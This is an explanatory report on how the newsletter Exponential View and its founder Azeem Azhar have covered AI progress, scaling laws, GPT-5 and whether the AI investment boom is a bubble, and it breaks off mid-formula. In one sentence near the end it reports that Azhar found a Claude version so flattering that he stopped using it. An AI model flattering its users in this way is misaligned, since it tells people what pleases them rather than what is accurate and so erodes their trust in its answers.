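# How Exponential View has covered AI progress and the generative AI boom

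## What is Exponential View, and how did it explain AI before and after ChatGPT?

Exponential View is a newsletter, podcast and research group that covers how new technologies change business and society. Azeem Azhar, a British entrepreneur, investor and former journalist, started it in April 2015, according to *Azeem Azhar*, his entry in the business directory The Org. The group was covering artificial intelligence (AI) well before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI is now the subject of its annual report and its newest publication.

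About ten people work at Exponential View, from an office in London, with backgrounds ranging from astrophysics to consulting. The newsletter has nearly 170,000 subscribers on Substack, who get two editions a week, according to *Model Behavior* (Azhar and Swedback, 2026), an interview published by the platform. That number does not separate paying readers from free ones. Subscriptions are the largest source of income, managing director Marija Gavrilov told Substack. Some issues go only to paying members, such as *What Anthropic is really listing* (Azhar, 2026), which offered them a "sketchbook" of raw notes and unfinished ideas. When the Substack list passed 100,000, about nine years after Azhar's first email, Exponential View counted nearly 200,000 further recipients on LinkedIn and thousands more through enterprise subscriptions.

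The group publishes a weekly AI Investment Brief for professional investors and *The State of the AI Economy*, a yearly estimate of the size of the generative AI business. Readers of the brief sometimes get material before newsletter members do. In November 2026, for example, *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026) gave members a view of the turmoil in AI stocks that the brief's readers had received the day before.

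Azhar has money in the field too. In *Azeem Azhar* (2022), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's transcript of a talk in Cambridge, the centre's director, Gina Neff, introduces him as an active start-up investor with holdings in AI, remote work and climate technology. The Org credits him with more than 50 start-up investments since 1999. An investor in AI start-ups gains when others think well of the sector, and a firm that sells analysis of AI gains while the subject stays important. Both interests are reasons to judge his views on, say, an AI bubble by the figures behind them and to give his reputation less weight, though neither makes those views wrong.

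The group's internal research system, Prism, stores and indexes what the team reads, from academic papers and news notes to tweets, and anyone on the staff can search it while writing. Azhar built it because he thinks a research house should be consistent from week to week. He told Swedback that if he praises self-driving cars and later attacks them, he needs to be explicit that his view has changed. Outsiders cannot search Prism, so they can check the group's consistency only by reading the newsletter. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, do much of the monitoring and data collection, and the group spends around $10,000 a month on AI tools. Azhar still starts nearly every piece with a fountain pen, because he finds that the models "second-guess your thinking" if he uses them too early.

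### The ideas he brought to AI

Most of the vocabulary comes from Azhar's first book, published in September 2021. McKinsey's *Author Talks* lists it as *The Exponential Age* in the United States and *Exponential* in the United Kingdom. According to Tech Brew's *Tech is improving at an exponential rate* (2021), the book identifies four families of technology that will define the coming decades: computing, renewable energy, biotechnology and additive manufacturing, which includes 3D printing. Azhar calls them general-purpose technologies. The steam engine and electricity are older examples. Each found uses in almost every industry and reorganized work and cities.

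He defines an exponential technology as one that improves by more than 10% a year, at roughly fixed cost, for decades. In a podcast interview with Microsoft (2021), he gave the threshold as "at least 10% every year on a compounded basis". A product that improves by 10% a year, compounded, is $1.1^{10} \approx 2.59$ times as good after ten years, whereas it would be only twice as good if each year's gain were 10% of its original performance. After thirty years of compounding, it is more than 17 times as good. At 40% a year, which is roughly a doubling every two years, it is about 29 times as good after ten years.

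Growth of 2% a year is also exponential mathematically, so Azhar's 10% threshold is a somewhat arbitrary minimum speed. He needs a rate high enough to transform prices within a working life. His examples easily exceed the threshold. For instance, sequencing a human genome cost about $1 billion in 2000 and, by his account in 2022, $100 to $200.

Why should anything improve so steadily? Azhar's main answer is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production in 1936. The law holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles. In Cambridge Azhar explained it with lockdown bread, where the first loaf is terrible and the eighth is much better. Eight loaves are three doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20% (a rate chosen here for the arithmetic), the eighth loaf costs $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the first.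 In general, with a learning rate $r$, the $n$th unit costs

$$C_n = C_1 (1-r)^{\log_2 n}.$$

In that formula, costs depend on cumulative production rather than time, so they fall at a steady yearly rate only while production keeps multiplying. With a 20% learning rate, a technology stays above Azhar's 10% threshold if cumulative output doubles at least once every 2.3 years or so. If demand weakens, yearly improvement slows, though the law still holds.

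He adds two more drivers. The first is standards, which let a small team build one component and rely on others for the rest. The makers of an early speech recognition program he used in the 1990s had to supply their own microphone and word processor, while their successors can plug into existing software. The second is networks of trade, finance and information, which enlarge markets and spread knowledge faster.

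Technology adoption follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. This curve has become steeper. According to Baillie Gifford (2021), an interview by the investment firm, the telephone and the car each took over 50 years to reach 75% of Americans, mobile phones and the internet took 25, and smartphones took under ten.

The framework is also easiest to misuse with S-curves, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. In the standard mathematical version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the remaining room for growth. A product that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at nine-tenths of its initial rate, so a forecaster gets very little warning of the slowdown. Azhar ran into this problem himself in Cambridge, when he said that his curve could be laid over iPhone sales, Norwegian purchases of electric cars and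 Netflix's revenues, then added that Netflix had fitted "until this year".

The book's central claim is that laws, regulators, firms and habits change slowly, in roughly a straight line, and fall further behind the technology. Azhar calls this distance the exponential gap. His examples include families that still have no settled rule about teenagers' phones at dinner and Cornish households that have solar panels but must deal with rules written for a national electricity market of large power stations.

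"Linear" is a loose description of how institutions change, since no unit measures how much a parliament or a custom improves in a year. Institutions also move at very different speeds in Azhar's own examples. He praised financial regulators for creating "sandboxes", in which firms can try new services under supervision, and thought that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had been more useful than the United Nations after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He expected a period of adjustment and did not think the gap was permanent.

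Azhar rejects technological determinism, the belief that inventions dictate how society develops. Yet when an audience member asked whether to slow the technology or speed up the institutions, he answered that slowing the technology is very hard, because knowledge cannot be taken back and a country that holds back will be outcompeted. He thinks people can still choose the direction of change, which they influence through values, stories and political pressure. This leaves much less room for choice than his rejection of determinism first suggests, and it is why his writing on AI returns so often to institutions.

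### Covering AI before ChatGPT

Within this scheme AI belongs to the computing family, which Azhar said in 2022 makes calculation ever cheaper. Deep learning links cheap calculation to clever software. Older "symbolic" AI followed rules that programmers wrote. A deep learning system is a network of simple units in many layers, with adjustable numbers on the connections between them. Training shows the network examples, measures its errors and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce those errors. This takes a great deal of compute (the computing power used to train or run a model).

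The method's most famous early success came in games. Chess programs had beaten the best humans by 1997, but Go has far more possible positions, and no program had beaten a top player until AlphaGo, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, defeated Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* ranks AlphaGo's success among the most influential demonstrations that deep learning had overtaken the symbolic approach.

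DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis appeared on Azhar's podcast on 21 October 2020. The published summary, Exponential View's *DeepMind's Journey from Games to Fundamental Science* (2020), calls games "the perfect training ground" for algorithms. It describes deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial, error and reward, as the basis for AI systems that could go on to solve engineering problems and eventually make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Part of this came true in 2024, when Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

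Two weeks before interviewing Hassabis, Azhar had interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about a different route. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a large language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then write its own. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Dynamically Typed's newsletter item *OpenAI's GPT-3* pointed out that the model's size was less interesting than the ability it allowed. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training.

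By then, researchers had described scaling laws, observed patterns in which a model's prediction error falls as model size, data and compute grow. Their form resembles Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative output and error in place of cost. For a writer who already believed that compute would keep getting cheaper, this was a reason to expect better AI, although how far the pattern would continue became the subject of a long dispute.

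The summary of the Altman episode, Exponential View's *How GPT-3 Is Shaping Our AI Future* (2020), calls GPT-3 the most impressive language-generating AI in the world. The two men discussed what it meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most mental work, and how AGI could reduce inequality or worsen it. They also discussed how governance would have to change as technology companies grew more powerful, so they were already talking about the exponential gap a year before the book came out. Of the two routes, Altman's led to ChatGPT, which used reinforcement learning in a later stage of its training.

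Azhar also heard from people who were not building these systems. Exponential View's list of past podcast episodes includes a conversation with the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of deep learning, titled "Beyond Deep Learning". It also includes conversations with Joanna Bryson, Rumman Chowdhury and Meredith Whittaker on responsibility and power.

By May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, he was showing audiences generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request. In Cambridge he presented two pictures. The first, from 2016, was a computer's attempt to draw a baseball player throwing a ball, which he had found "mind boggling" at the time. The second was a week old and depicted Mount Everest as a cake. He used it to argue against the common complaint that machine learning can only work from existing data, since there is no Everest made of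 cake to copy. The example does show that a model can combine familiar things in a new way. But the training data would certainly have included many mountains and cakes, so the picture is weaker evidence that a model can produce things further from its data.

The pair of pictures also exposes a gap in the argument. Anyone can check whether solar power and genome sequencing improve by 10% a year, because they can be measured in price per watt and price per genome, but Azhar had no such unit for AI. He could document exponential change in the cost of calculation, but he relied on examples to extend the claim to AI's abilities. In one, an Irish teenager who had never programmed before built a model for a science competition that read cervical smear images more accurately than a typical consultant. She used techniques that Stanford researchers had written up only three years earlier. Azhar made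 clear that this was a laboratory result and that no hospital had used the system. The story is fairly good evidence of how fast knowledge now spreads, but much weaker evidence of how fast AI improves.

### The first year of ChatGPT

Azhar's early response to ChatGPT was to design a board game with it, which he described to subscribers around February 2023. Bill Thompson, a BBC researcher and friend of his, retold the exercise in a BBC blog post, *Expanding Our Horizons With ChatGPT*. The game combined two existing games, Ticket to Ride and Azul, with a theme of discovering the chemical elements and characters drawn from historical chemists.

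Thompson had been a sceptic, but this game and another friend's account of writing code with GPT-3 persuaded him that such tools could be tireless collaborators in creative work. He kept his other doubts. He wrote that the models have no intentions and that people supply the meaning they think they find in the output, and Google's new chatbot Bard had just made an embarrassing error about the James Webb Space Telescope. The game showed that an experienced user could steer ChatGPT through a long project with many constraints. Thompson reported no play-test and no comparison with a game designed unaided, so the evidence is anecdotal, though telling for the time.

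The podcast, then part of the Harvard Business Review's "HBR Presents" line, turned heavily to AI in 2023. Azhar recorded short episodes on whether language models would reshape economies, where jobs would come from and what would become of the web. He also re-released old interviews. When the Altman conversation ran again in May, he reminded listeners that AI was "not a new topic here" (Azhar, 2023, *Azeem's Picks*). A television series and podcast followed in September, with guests including Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the rival AI company Anthropic (Azhar, 2023, *Introducing Exponentially with Azeem Azhar*).

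Azhar gave his fullest assessment of the year in a column for GZERO Media, an outlet that covers world politics, during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November 2023. He wrote that cryptocurrency was a bust and the metaverse a pipe dream, but that large language models seemed "like the real deal". His first piece of evidence was that the largest technology companies, most of which had underestimated ChatGPT, were now hurrying to catch up. Alphabet, Google's parent, had put its AI staff under Hassabis, and Amazon had agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic. These moves show how seriously executives took the technology, though they had taken the metaverse seriously too.

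The column's better evidence was an experiment by Harvard Business School and the Boston Consulting Group with nearly 800 consultants. Those who used ChatGPT finished their tasks 25.1% faster on average, and the quality of work rose by 43% among the weaker half. Azhar noted that forecasters had for years expected AI to automate routine desk work first and leave lawyers, strategists and policy staff unaffected. He thought the result threw this received wisdom "out the window".

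The column leaves out a task that the researchers included because it was beyond the model's abilities. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The full results show that AI helped skilled workers a good deal on some tasks and misled them on others, and that they could not always tell which was which.

Azhar then returned to the concerns of his book. He had told the Cambridge audience that he was "not a big believer in the idea that robots take jobs" and that he worried more about the balance of power between firms and workers. In the column, he similarly saw that year's Hollywood screenwriters' strike as a fight over how to divide the gains from a technology. He compared it with the early Industrial Revolution, when owners took most of the benefit until labour movements helped wages catch up. He also predicted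 that employees would find ChatGPT so useful that they would ignore their employers' security rules to use it.

Azhar thought governments had done little to adapt their institutions after the internet went mainstream in the 1990s, and that the faster pace of AI gave them less time to do so. But he also saw risks in rash regulation and in a process that left out groups without the money to lobby. He expected at least as much turmoil in the year ahead, and hoped for wider agreement on how to govern the technology. Within three weeks, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. It is harder to judge whether his hope for agreement was met, because Azhar admitted that nobody yet knew what "effective" governance of AI would mean.

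## How did it read scaling laws and the claims that progress was slowing?

Azhar had no measure of AI progress comparable to solar power's price per watt. Scaling laws seemed to provide one, since anyone can plot a model's prediction error.

Azhar's essay on scaling laws begins with the history of AI, in which general methods that learn from more data have repeatedly beaten systems whose designers wrote in their knowledge by hand. It explains that because error falls predictably as models grow, a laboratory can estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it. Larger models have also gained abilities that nobody planned, such as learning a task from a few examples, as GPT-3 did. Azhar then considers what might stop this progress. Training costs keep rising, the supply of human-written text is finite, and the models learn inefficiently, needing far more text than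 any person reads.

The argument is weakest where it links falling error to unplanned abilities. Researchers have measured the fall in error over many orders of magnitude, but no law connects a given error to a given ability.

### What prediction error leaves out

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of one. Its error, or loss, over a text of $N$ tokens is the average

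$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 3 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among three equally likely options.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants AI developers to adopt this as a common measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) includes the company's own results, which laboratories rarely publish. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures as a log-perplexity ($L$ in the formula) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that has produced groundbreaking mathematics. In natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. The numbers alone don't show that models began doing original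 mathematical research during the last step.

One reason is that many tasks fail if any step is wrong, so steady improvement on individual steps looks like a sudden new ability. On a ten-step problem of this kind, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time.

In June 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had complained in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that people misread scaling laws in this way. They wrote that perplexity is "more or less irrelevant to end users", who care about which abilities a model acquires.

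Loss also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Anthropic's chief science officer made this objection to Pachocki's proposal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with a capability index called AECI:

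| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but came third on the index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140.

### The "wall" of late 2024

The first serious claims of a slowdown centered on GPT-4.5. In November 2024, when the model was still code-named Orion, Axios (2024) reported that some OpenAI employees expected limited improvement from it, and that the industry was losing faith in ever bigger models.

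OpenAI had meanwhile found another use for compute. Its o1, released that September, was a reasoning model, which uses more compute on each answer to work through intermediate steps. Its successor, o3, followed in December. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* lists o3's scores, including 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take expert mathematicians hours, and a competitive programming rating that would rank it 175th in the world. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable reasoning model that anyone could download, so OpenAI did not lead in the technique for long.

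Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the claim that scaling had hit a wall was true only "in a very narrow sense". In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted (dated 23 December in Willison (2024)), Clark accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he argued that the scaling curve had, if anything, steepened, because compute used after training now counted too.

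Azhar sided with the optimists. According to the show notes for Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, he agreed with Sam Altman that AGI would probably arrive soon. In *What it will take for AI to scale (energy, compute, talent)*, a podcast episode about the next 24 months, he took it as given that the technology was "improving rapidly" and expected energy, compute and talent to run short before the method reached its limits.

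Narayanan and Kapoor, now writing with Benedikt Ströbl, doubted that the new method would help with every kind of work. Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, summarized their essay and quoted it at length. They argued that extra reasoning helps where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code, but that it is hard to see how it would help a model translate into a language whose idioms were missing from its training data. They also advised readers to discount the views of industry insiders, who have a commercial interest in optimism and have acted on it before. Azhar, who invests in AI start-ups, has some of the same interest.

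Their deeper complaint was that both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. Applications already lagged far behind what models could do, partly because of a "capability-reliability gap". A model may complete a task often enough to impress people but fail too often to work unsupervised. They asked readers to imagine a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. A slowdown or acceleration in capabilities might therefore matter less than it seemed. They conceded that reasoning models seemed more reliable.

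A month later the philosopher Toby Ord attacked the scaling laws themselves. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) takes the best-known graph from OpenAI's 2020 paper and reads the numbers on its axes. The line slopes down reassuringly, but halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. If accuracy $a$ is the reciprocal of the loss, the compute required is

$$C = k\,a^{20},$$

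and $2^{20}$ is just over a million. The exponents for data and model size are 11 and 13. Ord found the same pattern in OpenAI's chart for o1, where accuracy rises in a straight line only because each equal step along the axis multiplies the compute.

Some of this poor return may be unavoidable. Text is never fully predictable, so loss has a floor, and no amount of resources can halve the loss of a model already near it. Halving the loss is also an odd target, given how much GPT-4 and its successors gained from much smaller reductions. Ord acknowledged that the practical and financial value of AI might grow much faster than the technical measures. He concluded that progress was impressive per year but not per unit of resources.

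That distinction is awkward for Azhar, who describes exponential technologies as improving at *roughly fixed cost*. By the estimates Ord used, the compute in frontier training runs was growing fourfold every year. Exponential View did track costs. A reader's blog post, A Learning Day's *Exponential progress* (2025), describes three charts the newsletter published in June 2025. They showed a year of large gains in mathematics and coding, a doubling every seven months in the length of tasks AI could complete, and a steep fall in the electricity used per token. The last chart only partly addresses Ord's point, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so cheaper tokens do not necessarily make the answer cheaper.

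Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also saw a limit ahead for reasoning models. The compute used for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every few months, which was possible because it started small. At that rate it would match that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and its growth would then have to slow to the fourfold annual rate of those runs.

### The paradox of GPT-5

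OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and much of the press took it as proof that AI progress had plateaued. Newport reported in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that over 4,000 users had petitioned for the return of GPT-4o, and that Gary Marcus called the new model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall and quoted Azhar, who had called GPT-5 "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

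On 14 August he gave his subscribers a longer answer, *The paradox of GPT-5*, built around five paradoxes. He began with moving goalposts. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 33% of judges in five-minute conversations, and its makers said it had passed the Turing test. In 2025 judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. By then people no longer gave the test much importance and had moved on to formal benchmarks, which models later beat too.

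Azhar thought the same thing had happened to GPT-5 within months. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, GPT-4 scored 38.8% and GPT-5 85.7%. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4o scored 4.5% and GPT-5 65.7%. But most users were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which they had been using since the spring. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* makes the same complaint about press reviewers, who had compared GPT-4 with much older technology and GPT-5 with many recent rivals.

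The next paradox is that GPT-5's mistakes were more jarring because it made fewer of them than earlier models, both in OpenAI's tests and in Azhar's own use. Standing outside the oldest Italian restaurant in Tokyo, he asked GPT-5 to name the city's oldest Italian restaurant, and it named another. When he pressed, it could recount the full history of the one in front of him. He also noticed that he was checking its work less, which makes a rare error more likely to slip through. Errors also accumulate when an agent works alone. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 25-step task goes wrong with probability $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or about 22%, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never catches one. Another paradox is that the more capable an assistant is, the more its helpful defaults steer the person using it.

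In a podcast that September, Azhar attributed the disappointment to the shifting goalposts and what he called "negative space", a drawing term for the empty area around a subject. GPT-5's mistake about the Tokyo restaurant, for example, stood out because the model evidently knew so much else about the city.

Both explanations plausibly account for why people perceived GPT-5 as a disappointment, but they would do so equally well if it had been no better than o3. Azhar's evidence of progress therefore has to come from his benchmark scores, which are less favourable to GPT-5 than he suggested. In December 2024, eight months earlier, OpenAI had announced 88% for o3 on both tests. The comparison is a little unfair, since that version of o3 never went on sale and used an enormous amount of compute on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Still, the scores show that most of the large improvement since GPT-4 had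 happened by the end of 2024. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz drew this conclusion at the time, writing in *GPT-5* that the model was a relatively small advance because o1 and o3 had "already covered a lot of ground".

Azhar also raised his own standard for machine intelligence. He suggested that a truly intelligent system, taught only what people knew in Isaac Newton's day, could rediscover the next 300 years of science, and he said GPT-5 was "nowhere close". No human would pass this test either. In the same essay he called AGI a problematic term, which is in tension with his earlier agreement that it was probably coming soon.

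By June 2026 he had a better account of why a new model can disappoint. In *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (Krugman, 2026), he told the economist Paul Krugman that models improve "non-monotonically". A new release may get worse on some of the twenty or thirty public benchmarks used to test it, because developers give up one ability to gain another. He had found one recent version of Claude so flattering that he went back to ChatGPT. Unlike moving goalposts, this explanation is about the models themselves, so anyone can check it against the benchmark scores. After visiting about a dozen AI laboratories in China, he also praised their efficiency, but noted that the engineers there were using Claude for their own coding.

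### What the 2026 data show

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, shows no plateau beginning in late 2024 or with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when o1 was released. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Azhar was right in August 2025, when people disagreed about whether progress had stalled, that it had not. But a merged index hides the trade-offs he described to Krugman, because a model can set a record while getting worse at one user's particular task.

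The pessimists of late 2024 were right about the narrower claim that pretraining was improving slowly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed Pachocki's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's after two years of work, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So the employees who were underwhelmed by Orion had good reason to be, and the gains of 2024 and 2025 came largely from reasoning and reinforcement learning, as Clark had said.

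From about February 2026, the loss fell seven times faster, at 0.156 a year. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka took the data as rare confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining had not plateaued (Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This faster decline is less than a year old and is based on only a handful of models. The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase, so better training on code would lower the loss without necessarily improving, say, translation. Kaplan warned that developers can shift such numbers through their choice of training mix and test format.

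Azhar's early confidence rested on compute getting cheaper and laboratories using more of it. But Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Ord's Forethought essay puts GPT-4 at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so these models used less than five times as much compute. On the 2020 curve that Ord analyzed, five times the compute lowers the loss by only about 8%.

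This weakens both the simplest version of the scaling argument, in which bigger training runs produce better models, and Ord's criticism. He had dismissed algorithmic improvements because they leave the unfavourable exponent of 20 unchanged and only divide the compute needed by about three each year. But those yearly reductions compound, and they seem to account for most of the progress.

Algorithms and compute are hard to separate, however, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. METR had estimated that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, brings the AI share below half by assuming that the company expanded its research computing to match. The model behind this makes software progress proportional to

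$$(\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45},$$

so doubling the compute with the same labor speeds progress up by 37%. Some algorithms also pay off only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented but useful example, a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Kaplan himself still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

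The idea of a capability-reliability gap has held up better than the predictions of a plateau. Exponential View's chart of task lengths doubling every seven months used benchmark tasks, and work inside the laboratories has proved messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of this kind with data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from Epoch's index were 33 times those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times those Google observed, and the difference was growing.

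Even so, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, twice the share in March. Progress was rapid, but someone still had to check everything. Azhar had a similar experience with his own research agent, R. Mini Arnold. He told Krugman that June that it was "sublime" when it worked, but that it broke every four or five days.

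## Did it think the AI boom was a bubble?

AI can keep improving and still lose money for the companies that build it. Since September 2025 Azhar has argued that investment in AI is a boom, not a bubble, though he accepts that it could become one. He and his colleague Nathan Warren explained why in *Is AI a bubble?* (2025), a free Exponential View essay.

Azhar and Warren defined a bubble as a 50% fall in share values that lasts at least five years, together with a similar fall in productive investment. In a boom, sales and profits eventually catch up with prices. By that definition, nobody can confirm an AI bubble until five years after a crash. They therefore compared AI with earlier booms on five gauges, each rated green, amber or red.

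| Gauge | Warning sign | Earlier booms | AI in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic strain (investment as a share of GDP) | Amber above 1%, red above 2% | US railways about 4%, telecoms about 1% | 0.9%, green |
| Industry strain (capital expenditure divided by revenue) | Revenue fails to rise toward at least half of capital expenditure | Railways about 2, telecoms just under 4 | About 6, amber |
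| Revenue growth (time to double) | A sustained fall in customer spending | Railways growing 22% a year before the crash, telecoms 16% | Doubling in about a year, green |
| Valuation heat (share price divided by yearly earnings) | A ratio of 50 to 60 | Railways about 20, Nasdaq about 72 in the dot-com boom | Nasdaq about 32, green |
| Funding quality (a judgement about who is lending and how) | Companies' own cash covers under 25% of capital expenditure | Debt averaged 46% of US railroads' assets | "Greenish" |

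Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Azhar and Warren expected $370 billion of it worldwide in 2025, and Azhar forecast $800 billion a year by 2030. Spending grew much faster than he forecast. By June 2026 Exponential View put the year's total at $848 billion, up from $459 billion in 2025, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. These totals include spending that the $370 billion figure left out. Scaling the 2026 total down in proportion gives about $680 billion. If 70% of that goes to the United States, as Azhar and Warren assumed, the American share is about 1.6% of the country's GDP, which puts the first gauge at amber. The unscaled total would put it at the edge of red.

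The second gauge was the most worrying from the start. In Azhar (2025), in *Are we in an AI bubble?*, a podcast episode from October, the figures are about $60 billion of revenue and $400 billion of capital expenditure. Revenue therefore covered

$$\frac{60}{400} = 15\%$$

of the spending, or one dollar of sales for every $6.70 invested. This was a worse ratio than railways or telecoms had before they crashed, yet the reading was amber. Azhar and Warren pointed out that customers were competing for capacity and that Microsoft's cloud business had once spent 70% to 90% of its revenue on capital expenditure. But AI was spending over 600%.

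Their best argument was the third gauge, revenue growth, because railway and telecom revenue had been growing slowly before those crashes and then shrank. By mid-2026, AI revenue had already passed the $100 billion they had conservatively forecast for the year.

The fourth gauge is easier to dispute, because an average for the whole Nasdaq can hide extreme prices. Thornhill (2025) noted in the *Financial Times* column *AI's double bubble trouble* that the data company Palantir was trading at 225 times its expected earnings. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion but was on course to burn $8.5 billion that year, so it had no earnings from which to calculate a ratio. Thornhill thought there was probably a financial bubble on top of an industrial one.

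Azhar and Warren trusted the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to pay for much of the construction from their profits. They were less sure of neoclouds, newer firms that rent out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them. One neocloud, CoreWeave, had $8 billion of debt and depended on two customers.

### A red gauge and a looser rule

In September, Azhar's rule was that two red gauges meant bubble territory and "time to sell up". By November the rule was looser. *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reports that up to one red now meant a boom, two called for caution, and three or more meant a bubble. Industry strain had just turned red, partly because Exponential View had switched from forecasts for 2025 to the previous twelve months' figures. Valuations and funding had moved to amber.

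The history in the September essay fits the stricter rule better. Azhar and Warren listed two red gauges before the telecoms crash (revenue growth and funding quality) and two in the dot-com boom (industry strain and valuations). Under the looser rule, both cases would have warranted only caution. But in early 2026 Azhar wrote in *Markets & Investment* that at least three gauges had been red before the railway and telecoms crashes. He may have had good reasons to recalibrate, since Exponential View had tested the dashboard against past cycles, but neither he nor Nolan explains the change. The change matters because it came just as the first AI gauge turned red.

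By then, Azhar rated two of his gauges amber and none red. Industry strain had fallen from 6.1 to 4.7, still above his figure for the telecoms peak, and he expected it to drop below 3 by the second quarter. It probably fell more slowly. Dividing 2026's $848 billion of capital expenditure by annualized AI revenue that June gives 4.8. Counting only the $535 billion above the pre-AI trend gives 3.1. Both results are above 3, though neither calculation is the official gauge.

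His verdict did not change. In Substack's interview with him, published in November 2026, the question of whether a bubble was bound to burst included a link to an Exponential View post called *Still no bubble* (Azhar and Swedback).

### How much money does AI make?

The second and third gauges depend on an estimate of AI revenue, which was hard to make because OpenAI and Anthropic were private and the big cloud companies combined AI sales with their other sales. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found that published figures for 2025 differed by a factor of 40, from $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to nearly $1.5 trillion for AI spending of every kind. He thought none of the figures was wrong, because they measured different things.

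Exponential View addressed the question in *The State of the AI Economy*, published in June 2026. The team built financial models of more than 1,000 firms from company filings, executives' statements, press reports and cloud providers' disclosures, then removed double counting. For example, if a customer pays $100 for a coding app, the app's maker might pay $60 of that to Anthropic or OpenAI to use a model, and the model's developer might pay $30 to a cloud company for computing. Adding up the three companies' sales gives $190. Deduplicated revenue counts only what each company keeps, which is $40, $30 and $30, or $100 in total.

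By this method, generative AI earned $110 billion in the previous twelve months and had a run rate of about $175 billion. Both figures exclude China and any benefits that users don't pay for.

The $110 billion is trailing revenue, meaning sales that companies actually made. The run rate takes the latest month or quarter and multiplies it up to a full year. If revenue is $m$ in the latest month and has been growing by a factor of $g$ each month, the two are

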